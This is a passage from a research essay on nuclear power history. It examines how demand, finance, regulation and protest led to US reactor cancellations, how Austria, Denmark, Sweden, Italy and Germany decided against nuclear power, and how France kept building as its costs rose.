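An early date doesn't rule out opposition or safety concerns either. Utilities cancelled seven reactors in 1972, the first year of cancellations, and the Energy Information Administration records an objection to the site for six of them. Residents feared that one would release warm water into Cayuga Lake in New York, and environmentalists fought the use of the Hudson River to cool two more. Malibu was another of the six, and regulators thought the Perryman site in Maryland, meant for two reactors, was too close to people and hazardous materials. Hultman and Koomey's 40% therefore includes some reactors that utilities lost to the kind of concern AI Impacts has in mind.

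Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after the 1979 accident could have delayed reactors already under construction. The shortest construction times stayed at around five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, then rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974. By 1979, those later plants were probably too far along to change cheaply but not finished enough to avoid the changes. Koomey and Hultman doubt, however, that utilities would have ordered more reactors in the 1980s without the accident, because the economic obstacles would have remained.

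### Too much capacity and too little money

From 1960 to 1972, American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles demand roughly every ten years. Growth then fell to about 3% a year because the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 raised prices and weakened the economy.

Suppose a utility's peak demand was 10,000 megawatts in 1973. If it planned for 7% annual growth, it would prepare to supply 10,000 × 1.07¹⁰, or about 19,700 megawatts, in 1983. If demand grew only 3% a year, it would need 10,000 × 1.03¹⁰, or about 13,400 megawatts. The forecast would be 46% too high, and the excess of about 6,200 megawatts would equal the output of about five large reactors.

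The surplus appeared quickly. Utilities measure it by the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. They usually aim for 15 to 20%, enough to cover breakdowns and unexpected demand. Koomey and Hultman calculate that the national margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41% until 1984. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (GAO, December 1980) judged that capacity should be generally adequate until at least 1988, even though utilities were cancelling and delaying plants.

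Orders collapsed as early as 1975, but utilities were slow to lower their demand forecasts, so lower forecasts cannot fully explain the collapse. Forecasts made that year still put growth in peak demand at between 4.6% and 8.3% a year, depending on the region. By 1981 the range was 1.8% to 4.2%. Most utilities in 1975 therefore still expected to need many new plants, but they already had more than 150 unfinished reactors on order and were running short of money to build them.

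The oil embargo had raised the price of fuel, and inflation the cost of borrowing. State commissions were slow to approve higher electricity prices, so utilities' profits fell. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% of utilities had one of the two highest bond ratings, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter. By 1981, none had the highest and fewer than a quarter had the second highest. A benchmark American interest rate reached about 20% around the same time, although much of that compensated lenders for inflation.

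In 1981 the average utility's shares sold for 70% of their book value (the company's assets minus its debts). To raise $1 billion by selling shares at that price, a utility had to issue shares with a book value of about $1.43 billion, which reduced the value of each existing share. Cancelling a reactor could therefore help shareholders even if finishing it would have saved customers money.

In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which helped open electricity generation to independent companies. Those companies could not count on customers to cover cost overruns, so they had good reason to avoid reactors. As they grew, total generation outside the utilities rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. The law better explains why reactor orders did not return once the surplus had gone than why they stopped, since utilities ordered only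 two reactors in the year it passed and the independent producers took years to grow. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner quoted by Koomey and Hultman, therefore overstated its role when he wrote that nuclear construction stopped because of it.

### What happened to coal plants

Comparing reactors with coal plants can roughly separate the effect of weak demand from causes specific to nuclear power. Weak demand alone should have led utilities to cut back on both to a similar degree. From 1972 to 1982, utilities cancelled 39 fossil-fuel units with about 23,000 megawatts of capacity and 100 reactors with almost 110,000 megawatts, nearly five times as much.

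Utilities kept planning coal plants after they had lost interest in reactors. In 1982 they expected to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, much of which seemed likely to be cancelled, so some utilities clearly still needed new plants. *The Big Picture* (Patel, 2018) recounts that the owners of the Zimmer reactor in Ohio abandoned it in 1984, when it was 97% complete, and decided to convert it to coal. Meeting the NRC's requirements would have cost another $1.5 billion and taken two years. The NRC had stopped some of the work because of safety violations and poor management, so even in this case the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of the builder's own failings.

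The difference between coal and nuclear cancellations overstates the effect of opposition and safety rules. Reactors cost more and took longer to build than coal plants, so high interest rates and uncertain demand would have hurt them more even without opposition. A utility short of money also saves more by dropping its most expensive project. A count of cancellations does not show what share of planned plants of each type were dropped, and calculating that share for coal requires knowing how many coal plants utilities had planned.

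After inflation, reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. If the cost of reactors had also tripled, they would have been about 40% cheaper. Coal plants had to meet new air pollution rules in these years, so the tripling doesn't show how much costs would have risen without regulation. But the difference does show that something beyond general inflation and expensive equipment made reactors more expensive relative to coal plants.

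*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) gives some evidence that politics was part of the difference. It compared American power plants across states, looking at public opinion, state policy and interest-group activity. These political conditions were correlated with cost and construction time for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If badly run utilities or costly labour in certain states had caused the pattern, coal plants there would probably have been affected too.

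### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration's study also asked why owners cancelled the first 100 reactors. For expensive projects that had already come before a state commission, the researchers took the reasons from the commission's decision. For the rest they asked the company. Most reactors had more than one reason:

| Reason | Reactors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast of demand | 52 |
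| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Regulatory changes and uncertainty | 38 |
| Another source of power became cheaper | 18 |
| State refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason, but for five reactors they cited only a shortage of money. The mix of reasons changed little over the eleven years, except that utilities mentioned cheaper alternatives more often later on. Complaints about regulation did not become much more common after 1979, as they should have if the rules that followed Three Mile Island had transformed the industry's problems.

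A company explaining a loss of many millions of dollars has good reason to blame events outside its control, and the study warns that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. It also questions whether weak demand was always a sufficient reason to cancel a reactor. Even if customers used no more electricity than before, a new reactor could save money by replacing plants that burned expensive oil or gas. The study concludes that many of the cancelled reactors could have benefited customers in this way if completed.

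Individual projects show how the reasons combined. When Virginia Electric and Power cancelled two reactors at Surry in 1977, demand had fallen far short of its forecast, but the utility also blamed labour trouble, environmentalists and tighter federal controls. The Tennessee Valley Authority dropped two reactors at Phipps Bend in 1982 after aluminium plants closed and demand weakened. Forked River in New Jersey has the clearest link to the accident, because its owner shared a parent company with Three Mile Island. The owner cancelled the reactor in 1980, citing the financial damage from the accident and uncertainty about new rules. But it had already suspended construction in 1974 over money trouble and protests, and the reactor was less than 6% complete.

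### Which projects survived?

Aldrich and Berndt (2016), in *Replication Data for: Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, assembled data on 228 communities across the United States where companies tried to build a reactor between 1954 and 1996. For each one, they recorded the regulatory conditions, features of the reactor, and the county's population and politics. They then analyzed statistically which of these were associated with completion or cancellation, controlling for explanations that earlier researchers had proposed.

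In a 2014 draft of the paper, Berndt and Aldrich reported that the best predictors of the outcome were regulation, features of the reactor, and collective action, which broadly means people's ability to organise. Other social and economic conditions in the host community predicted it less well. This counts against the idea that companies simply finished reactors in poor or compliant places and abandoned them elsewhere, and it supports critics who say that regulation and opposition affected which projects survived.

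The result explains less about why orders stopped. Slowing demand and rising interest rates affected nearly every utility at about the same time, so a comparison between communities may miss much of their effect. If weak demand forced companies to drop half their reactors and they chose the ones with the most determined opponents, opposition would predict very well which reactors survived, even though the companies would have cancelled just as many without it. The data also include only projects that companies announced, so they cannot show why companies stopped announcing them.

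### Causes that fed one another

Regulation, cost, protest and demand are hard to separate because each could make the others worse. If a utility stops work for two years because demand is low, interest builds up on the money it has already spent. If the NRC tightens its fire rules during the pause, the utility also has to replace cables it has already installed. Managers can truthfully blame regulation for that expense, but the plant might have opened under the old rules if demand had stayed high. Koomey and Hultman suspect that slower demand was one of the most important causes of long construction times and high costs.

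The reactor costs that made utilities cancel plants could also have weakened demand for electricity. Safety rules made reactors more expensive, and utilities passed some of the cost on to customers, who then had a reason to use less electricity. Between 1970 and 1982 the average price of electricity rose by about 4% a year after inflation, having fallen for the previous twenty years. Fuel prices account for part of that increase, so reactor costs explain only some of the weakness in demand.

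Utilities' lack of money was also partly a political problem. A private utility could raise capital if its state commission allowed it to charge customers enough, and commissions were less generous to utilities that protesters had targeted. Higher bills led more people to oppose the plants, as at Seabrook, which made commissions even more reluctant to allow rate increases.

These loops make any statistical estimate difficult. If protest raises costs and high costs lead to cancellation, controlling for cost removes part of protest's effect, but ignoring cost overstates that effect because people also protest against projects that are expensive for other reasons. A convincing estimate would need something that changed protest or regulation in some places without affecting demand or finance, and no study described here has found such a change.

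### Two counterfactuals

In the same economy but without the opposition or the new safety rules, orders would still have fallen steeply after 1974, because utilities had too much capacity, too little money and more reactors on order than they could use. Their plans from 1982 help set an upper limit on what nuclear power could have gained. Utilities then expected to complete 54 gigawatts of coal and nuclear capacity between 1988 and 1991, or 13.5 gigawatts a year. Even if all of it had been nuclear, that would have been about a third of the 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they ordered each year from 1972 to 1974.

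Some of the cancelled reactors would probably have survived in this world. Utilities cited regulation for 38 of the first 100 cancellations, and states refused permission for six, so a few dozen is a reasonable guess. The number could be smaller because most of these projects had other problems, or larger because cheaper reactors would have been easier to finance and competed better with coal. Orders might also have resumed in small numbers in the 1980s, but GAO found that by 1989 utilities were generally avoiding large plants of any kind, including coal, and buying power from others instead.

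If demand had kept growing by 7% a year while opponents and regulators acted as they did, the surplus would have disappeared and utilities would have needed to double their capacity every decade. They would have finished more of the reactors they had started, since they blamed lower demand for about half of the cancellations. Coal would probably have gained more than nuclear power, though, because coal plants were quicker to build and their costs had risen less. A federal study in 1982 projected that new reactors opening in 1995 would have a significant cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

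Opponents making the same effort would also have found it harder to win if demand had been doubling every ten years. State officials could not legally reject a reactor over fears of radiation, so they often argued that customers did not need it. Wisconsin's regulators refused to certify the Tyrone reactor in 1979, saying its owner had not shown that the state needed the power. With demand growing that fast, they would have had to find another reason or risk shortages.

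## How did European countries come to reject nuclear power?

Some European countries decided to reject nuclear power, whereas American utilities stopped ordering reactors without any national decision to do without them. Austrian voters kept a finished reactor from opening, the Danish parliament removed nuclear power from the country's energy plans, and a German government negotiated the eventual closure of all the country's reactors. These decisions come closer to deliberate restraint than anything in the American record, although some were less decisive than people now remember.

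The table lists the main decisions in six countries. It includes Britain for contrast, since neither a vote nor a ban stopped British orders.

| Country | Main decision | Reactors affected | Latest major accident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum and ban, 1978 | 1 finished, never opened | None |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | 12 due to close by 2010, of which 2 did | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
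| Denmark | Parliamentary decision, 1985 | None built | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | 3 closed, 2 nearly finished ones converted | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | 19 closed from 2003 to 2023 | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| Britain | Government halt to orders, 1989 | 3 planned | Chernobyl, 1986 |

### Austria and Denmark before Chernobyl

Both of Austria's main parties supported nuclear power at first. Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government approved a plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1971, and planners expected two more to follow (Kirchhof 2020, *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*). In the early 1970s, more than half of the region's residents favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent, according to Bayer's study of Austria's turn against nuclear power, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*.

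Opposition grew faster in the far west of Austria, where about 20,000 people demonstrated against a planned Swiss reactor a few kilometres across the border. In 1976 the federal government began a series of public meetings on nuclear energy, assuming that critics would drop their objections once they knew more. But opponents filled the halls, and the national press reported their disputes with the invited experts.

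Party rivalry then led to a referendum. Kreisky wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening the plant. The party's leader refused in the summer of 1978, saying that the party accepted nuclear power in principle but that safety questions remained open. Bayer thinks the conservatives hoped to use the issue in the next election. Kreisky called the referendum expecting to win. Shortly before the vote, he hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no regardless of their views on nuclear power.

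On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people voted against opening the plant and 1,576,839 voted for it, according to Zwentendorf's *The Year 1978*, a history on the plant's website. The plant would have opened if 15,000 no voters had voted yes. In Vorarlberg, the state near the Swiss site, 84% voted no, while 55% in Vienna voted yes. Bayer attributes the defeat mainly to the People's Party, which did not ask its supporters to vote for the plant. Many supporters in its strongholds stayed at home.

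Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, but polls in the early 1980s showed growing support for the plant, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats proposed a second referendum. Members of parliament backed it by 91 votes to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority the government had required. The owners began winding up the company the same month. Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum* records that they had spent 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Within days of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, leading politicians from both big parties declared the project dead.

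Austria's refusal was a democratic choice and not a reaction to an accident, since it came almost five months before Three Mile Island. The vote was very close and partly about the chancellor's future, and the country might well have reversed it if Chernobyl had not made it permanent. Bayer concludes that the parties, rather than the protest movement, created Austria's anti-nuclear consensus. That is persuasive for the years after 1978, when the movement had largely dissolved, but the parties were fighting over nuclear power only because protesters had made it an issue.

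Denmark took longer to reject nuclear power and was less divided by the end. It relied heavily on Middle Eastern oil, so the 1973 oil crisis hit it hard, and early in 1974 utilities applied to build reactors. A new campaign group, the Organisation for Nuclear Information, asked for more time. Parliament postponed the licences and paid for a public debate with ministries, experts and protest groups that ran until 1976. In 1979 and 1980 the campaigners printed 2.3 million copies of a brochure on alternatives, enough for every Danish household. Parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985.

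Denmark is the clearest European example of a society that considered a technology and turned it down. The decision came eleven years after the first applications, and no accident forced its timing. Danes also had less to lose than their neighbours, since no utility had a half-built reactor to write off. Kirchhof explains that scientists and politicians had led the country's nuclear programme and that few Danish companies were interested in it.

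### Sweden's promise to close by 2010

The Swedish referendum of March 1980 sounds like a rejection of nuclear power, because all three options on the ballot promised to phase it out. The Centre Party had opposed reactors since 1973 and had left a coalition government over them in 1978. After Three Mile Island, the other parties agreed to a referendum, which kept the issue out of the 1979 election. Kireev, in *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*, gives the results:

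| Option | What it proposed | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish the reactors under construction, run up to 12, and close them when jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with public ownership and more energy saving | 39.1% |
| 3 | Close the six running reactors within ten years and never start the others | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

In Sweden, 58% of voters chose a phase-out that would first double the number of reactors from six to twelve, the last two of which started up in 1985. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls the lack of an option to keep nuclear power a major flaw in the vote. Without that option, we can't know how many of the 58% wanted reactors to close at all.

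The vote was only advisory. Parliament chose 2010 as the closing date, on the condition that Sweden could find other sources of power. This was difficult because the country had few fossil fuels and earlier laws protected its big northern rivers from new dams. In 1988, with Chernobyl's fallout fresh in people's minds, the government announced that it would close the first two reactors in the mid-1990s. Industry and trade unions objected. One estimate was that an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor and eliminate 50,000 to 100,000 jobs, and politicians dropped the plan in 1991.

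Only the two reactors at Barsebäck closed before the deadline, in 1999 and 2005. They stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, and Danes had campaigned against them for years. The Social Democrats agreed to the closures in 1997 in a deal with the Centre and Left parties. The owner sued and won a share in another nuclear plant as compensation. By the end of 2008, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, upgrades to the other ten reactors had added 1,050 megawatts, almost replacing the 1,200 megawatts lost at Barsebäck.

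By 2009, 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19% opposed it. Even the Centre Party had given up the phase-out, citing climate change and electricity prices, and parliament narrowly repealed the policy in June 2010. Four more reactors closed between 2016 and 2020. Their owners blamed low electricity prices, the cost of new cooling systems that regulators required, and a special tax on reactors. The tax dated from the late 1990s, when the government was trying to close Barsebäck, and after an increase in 2008 it made up about a quarter of the cost of running a reactor. This part of the old policy stayed in place after the repeal, until the main parties agreed in 2016 to abolish the tax.

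Accidents prompted both Sweden's referendum and its 1988 timetable for phasing out nuclear power, but their influence faded when the country faced the costs of closing reactors. Swedes had committed to the phase-out democratically, and they later abandoned most of it through the same democratic process.

### What Italians voted for in 1987

Italian citizens can use a national referendum to repeal a law but not to propose one. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had to find laws whose repeal would hurt the industry. Buonomo (2011), in *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, a briefing for the Italian Senate, sets out the three questions of November 1987 and the official results:

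| What voters could repeal | In favour of repeal |
|---|---|
| The power of a committee of ministers to choose a reactor site if local authorities missed the deadline | 80.6% |
| Payments to municipalities and regions that hosted nuclear or coal plants | 79.7% |
| Permission for Enel, the state electricity company, to help build and run reactors abroad | 71.9% |

Turnout was 65%. Voters were not asked whether Italy should close its reactors or stop building them, and Buonomo writes that no legal obstacle to nuclear power remained after the vote. The first government to respond wanted to continue within the new limits, and the next announced that it would stop some plants. In June 1990, the lower house of parliament voted to close the last two reactors for good.

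The government had some basis for claiming a mandate, though. Voters had removed the two usual ways to get a site, since the first law had let the government override a town that refused a reactor and the second had let it pay a town to accept one. Gerlini (2012), in *Public Opinion Strikes Back*, asks whether the result clearly expressed a wish to end all nuclear activity. It probably expressed a wish to build no more reactors, and politicians made the further decision to shut the ones that already worked.

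Chernobyl had more influence in Italy than in the other countries described here. Parliament had adopted a plan to expand nuclear power in March 1986, a month before the accident. The small Radical Party had been asking for a referendum since the late 1970s, but according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks*, the idea gained enough support only because of fear of the radioactive cloud. The Socialists and Communists, who had both favoured nuclear power, joined the campaign against it. The governing Christian Democrats, afraid of losing votes, left their supporters to vote according to conscience.

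One of Italy's four power reactors shut in 1982. The other three closed between December 1987 and July 1990 and had a combined capacity of 1,273 megawatts, according to figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. The government also converted two nearly finished reactors at Montalto di Castro into a conventional power station. They would have supplied 1,964 megawatts, more than the three closed reactors combined.

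Italy held a second referendum in June 2011. Silvio Berlusconi's government had returned to nuclear power in 2008 and wanted it to supply a quarter of the country's electricity by 2030. This time opponents could directly challenge the laws that allowed new reactors, and more than 94% of voters chose to repeal them. Italy's constitutional court had approved the referendum in January, before the meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, began in March. But the result would count only if more than half of the electorate voted, and no Italian referendum of this kind had reached that level since 1995. Fukushima may have decided the outcome by raising turnout. Dislike of Berlusconi also helped. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, acknowledged that many Italians treated the vote as a poll on him.

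### From Wyhl to the German parliament

West Germany's power companies had doubts about nuclear power before anyone protested. RWE and PreussenElektra, two of the largest, considered it expensive and technically uncertain, and they had plenty of German coal. Kirchhof describes how industry became enthusiastic only after the state had paid for research and infrastructure. By the early 1970s utilities were planning large reactors, including one at Wyhl, a village among vineyards in Baden-Württemberg, near the French border.

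When work began at Wyhl in February 1975, farmers and winegrowers occupied the site. Police removed them, but a few days later more than 28,000 demonstrators retook it, and protesters held it for months. French opponents joined in from across the Rhine. Wyhl played the same role in the German movement that Seabrook later played in the American one, and activists elsewhere copied the protesters' methods. Some later confrontations at other sites were much more violent.

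The court cases over Wyhl lasted ten years. In 1977 a court in Freiburg cancelled the construction permit because the design had no concrete shield in case the reactor's pressure vessel burst. A higher court reversed that judgment in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the permit in 1985, but the utility never built the plant. The state's premier had already announced in 1983 that Baden-Württemberg would not need it for at least another ten years. As in many American cases, opponents lost in court but delayed the project until weak demand made it unnecessary.

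Opponents of nuclear power had no large party on their side. Kirchhof draws on political scientists who compare how open governments were to outside criticism. Denmark was fairly open, so protesters there could work through official debates. West Germany was more closed, and its constitution did not provide for a national referendum on such a question. Protesters there therefore fought outside the system and then founded their own party, the Greens, in January 1980.

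The Greens, a new party, benefited from the voting system. Parties that win at least 5% of the vote get seats in the Bundestag, the national parliament, roughly in proportion to their votes. The Greens won 5.6% in 1983. They would probably have won no seats with that share in a system where only the leading candidate in each district is elected.

The Greens also put pressure on the Social Democrats, who had strongly supported nuclear power but were losing young voters to them. The Social Democrats had argued about reactors since the late 1970s and moved against them after losing power in 1982. In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the party resolved to phase them out within ten years.

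West Germany did not close its commercial reactors in response to Chernobyl, because Helmut Kohl's conservative government supported them and won the next three elections. But states had powers of their own, and North Rhine-Westphalia, which the Social Democrats governed, refused to let a completed experimental reactor at Kalkar start up. The project's backers gave up in 1991, and the site became an amusement park.

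Kirchhof notes that some German critics of nuclear power did not want later generations to accuse them of failing to act, as young Germans in the 1960s had accused their parents of failing to oppose the Nazis. This concern, whether about waste or accidents, was for people other than those making the choice, so it fits AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation better than a fear of living near a reactor does.

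### How a coalition turned protest into law

The Social Democrats won the 1998 election with 298 of the 669 seats in the Bundestag, 37 short of a majority. The Greens, with 6.7% of the vote, had 47. Together the two parties had a majority, and the Greens made a nuclear phase-out one of their conditions for joining a coalition.

A small party can gain a lot in a coalition, because it cares intensely about one policy and its larger partner needs its votes on everything else. But the Greens' larger partner, the Social Democrats, had already supported a phase-out for twelve years. The Social Democrats also had enough seats to form a majority with the Free Democrats, a pro-business party that favoured nuclear power. Protest had first led the Social Democrats to support a phase-out, and the coalition with the Greens then turned that position into a commitment.

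The government still had to avoid huge claims for compensation. In June 2000 it reached an agreement with the utilities, and this became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. The allowances totaled about 2,620 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 16 years of output at the rate the plants were then producing. A company could transfer an allowance from an old reactor to a newer one. In return, the government promised not to obstruct the plants while they used up their allowances.

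The ban on new reactors had little effect on the utilities, since none had started building one since 1982. AI Impacts attributes this to regulation that raised costs, though less than in the United States. The closures were the main constraint, but even they came late in the life of most plants. The first two reactors shut in 2003 and 2005, and the last would have closed in the early 2020s.

The law set allowances rather than closing dates, so an owner could keep an old reactor idle and wait for a friendlier government. In 2009 Angela Merkel's conservatives formed one with the Free Democrats. In October 2010 the Bundestag voted 308 to 289 to extend the allowances by an average of 12 years. Seven older reactors received 8 more years and ten newer ones received 14, which moved the final closures into the 2030s. The ban on new reactors stayed in place. Nuclear power then supplied about 22%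 of Germany's electricity, according to national statistics. AI Impacts gives both 30% and about 20% for that year, and the lower figure is closer.

### Fukushima and the last German closures

The extension had been in force for three months when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011 and led to meltdowns at Fukushima. Three days later, with large protests already under way, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to stop for safety checks. On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg, where the Wyhl protests had taken place, ended 58 years of conservative rule, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

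Merkel, a physicist by training, said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She appointed an ethics commission whose members included a cardinal and a sociologist as well as scientists. The commission recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June the Bundestag approved a phase-out by 513 votes to 79. Eight of the 17 remaining reactors never restarted, and the other nine received fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

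The Fukushima accident barely changed the physical danger to Germans, who do not face tsunamis. AI Impacts compares it to a "warning shot", an event that does limited damage but turns the public and politicians against a technology. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The comparison fits the speed of the reaction, but AI Impacts exaggerates the accident's role when it groups Germany with countries that decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima. The German parliament had made that decision nine years earlier, in 2002. After the accident, Germany closed eight reactors at once and returned the others to roughly the 2002 timetable. Without the accident, they would probably have run into the 2030s, unless another coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had shortened their operating lives again.

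Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 delayed Germany's nuclear phase-out once more, because the country had depended on Russian gas. Within the governing coalition, the Free Democrats wanted to keep the three remaining reactors running for longer, while the Greens would accept at most a short reserve period for two. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, ended the argument in October by ordering that all three could run until mid-April. Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, which by then supplied about 6% of the country's electricity, shut down on 15 April 2023. They were also the last three reactors that West Germany had started to build, all in 1982.

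Germany's phase-out was highly deliberate. Two very different governments passed it, the country argued for 25 years between the occupation at Wyhl and the agreement with the utilities, and almost every party supported the 2011 law. But voters never got to decide the question by itself, and their views changed. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59% called the closure a mistake and 34% thought it right. The law had matched public opinion in 2011, but the last plants closed after opinion had shifted, partly because their staffing, fuel and safety reviews had all been planned around the closing date.

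### Britain's reactors meet private investors

No British government of the period wanted to give up nuclear power. In 1979 Margaret Thatcher's ministers planned to order about one large reactor a year for ten years. They approved the first, Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast, in March 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl contaminated Welsh sheep pastures. The others did not go ahead, because the same government decided to sell the electricity industry.

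Until then a state-owned monopoly, the Central Electricity Generating Board, had built England's power stations and passed the cost on to customers. The Treasury expected it to earn 5% a year after inflation on new investments, rising to 8% in 1989. Private investors wanted a higher return, and sooner. Suppose a reactor costs £1 billion. If the owner repays that in equal amounts over 40 years at 5%, each year's payment is about £58 million. Over 20 years at 10%, it is about £117 million, which doubles the part of the electricity price that pays for construction.

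Investors also asked who would pay to dismantle the old reactors and deal with their used fuel. The board had set aside far too little for this. In July 1989 the government withdrew the oldest stations from the sale, and in November it withdrew the rest. It also suspended plans to order three more reactors like Sizewell B until it reviewed the industry's future in 1994. Customers paid a levy of about 10% on their electricity, and most of the money supported the nuclear stations that remained in public hands.

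British ministers had chosen to let investors judge the cost of power stations, and investors found reactors too expensive. Neither voters nor ministers had sought the resulting halt. Some of that cost came from safety, since dismantling a plant and storing its waste are expensive mainly because radiation is dangerous. But investors were protecting their own money, so Britain does not meet AI Impacts' test, even though it ended up, like Germany, with no new orders.

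The review ended in 1995 with a decision to offer no public money for new reactors. Ministers then prepared to sell the more modern stations as a company called British Energy. That December, before the sale, the industry dropped its plans for two further reactors at Sizewell and Hinkley Point.

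## Why did some countries keep building?

Among the countries that kept building, France is the most useful comparison because it faced most of the pressures that stopped reactors elsewhere. Its protesters were as determined as American ones, its reactors also became more expensive, and it needed far less electricity than officials had forecast. France still completed 58 large reactors, in a programme that would supply nearly 80% of its electricity and was still being finished when British investors turned away from new reactors in 1989. South Korea and China later built long series of their own.

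### The Messmer plan

In 1969 President Georges Pompidou dropped France's own gas-cooled reactors in favour of American water-cooled designs. By the end of 1973 the state-owned power company, EDF, had ordered six, which French firms would build under licence from Westinghouse. France had little fuel of its own, and after the oil crisis hit, the government of Prime Minister Pierre Messmer decided in March 1974 to order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that the National Assembly first debated the energy programme in May 1975, and only briefly.

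Grubler (2009) explains in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that French officials had wanted a large expansion even before the oil crisis. The main decisions came from an advisory commission of civil servants, EDF managers and industrialists, many of whom had trained at the same few engineering schools. EDF managed the construction itself, and from 1975 a single company, Framatome, supplied the reactors. EDF ordered them in batches and tried not to alter the design partway through a batch. Its former head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that managers would save even a brilliant improvement for the next series.

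Opponents in France had few chances to intervene. The law required a public inquiry into each site, but the government's local representative only collected written comments, and nobody could question the company at a hearing. EDF could compare several sites and choose the one with the least resistance. Courts suspended construction permits twice, at Flamanville and Belleville, and the country's highest administrative court lifted both suspensions within six months. The French government never refused a licence. American regulators never formally rejected a construction permit either, so the two systems differed mainly in how much delay and expense opponents could cause builders.

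France kept building even as public support for nuclear power fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978. In the summer of 1977, a demonstration at Creys-Malville, where France was building an experimental type of reactor called Superphénix, left one person dead and about 100 injured. François Mitterrand ran for president in 1981 promising to pause new orders until after a national debate and a referendum. After he won, the debate lasted only two days, in parliament. His government cut the next round of orders from nine reactors to six but continued the program.

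EDF also kept building for several years despite weak demand. In 1973 the advisory commission forecast that France would use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430 billion. American utilities responded to similar errors by cancelling reactors, while EDF exported its surplus and promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes. EDF's debt reached about 230 billion francs by the end of the 1980s.

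Even so, the surplus eventually slowed the programme. After 1986 EDF ordered only two more reactors of that generation, and work on the next reactor did not begin until December 2007. France had a long gap in construction even though its government wanted nuclear power, simply because it had built enough. This supports the view that American orders would have fallen steeply even without opposition, though a utility like EDF would probably have finished more of the reactors already on order.

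### French costs rose too

For decades outsiders did not know what French reactors had cost. In 2000 the government published yearly totals for the whole programme, but not the cost of each plant. Grubler estimated reactor costs by dividing each year's spending among the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on a reactor starts low, peaks partway through and tapers off. The estimates rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt for early reactors to 14,500 for the last four, adjusted for inflation. Grubler concluded that costs had multiplied by about 3.5 in the country with the best conditions for keeping them down.

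In 2012 France's national audit office published the construction cost of each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used these figures to show that Grubler's estimates were about right for the early plants but much too high for the later ones. They put the increase between the first pair and the last at 1.5 times. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since Grubler's totals included interest during construction and the audit figures did not.

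The measured cost increase also depends on which reactors are chosen as the last pair. The two at Civaux cost 1.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first pair, but the two at Chooz, which have the same design, cost almost twice as much. The table shows the simple average cost for each series, calculated from the audit figures, alongside Grubler's construction times.

| Series | Size, megawatts | Reactors | Mean construction time, months | Average overnight cost, 2010 euros per kilowatt |
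|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 | 1,440 |

Costs mostly rose when EDF changed the design. Grubler blames the move to larger reactors and the wish to replace Westinghouse's design with a French one, and thinks safety improvements played a small part. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give safety more weight because reactors with fewer unplanned outages and emergency shutdowns had cost more to build. They also found that repetition helped a little, with costs about 0.6% lower for each earlier reactor of the same type. That estimate is fragile because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together. They could not separate these effects with an ordinary regression, so they used a technique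 that first merges related variables.

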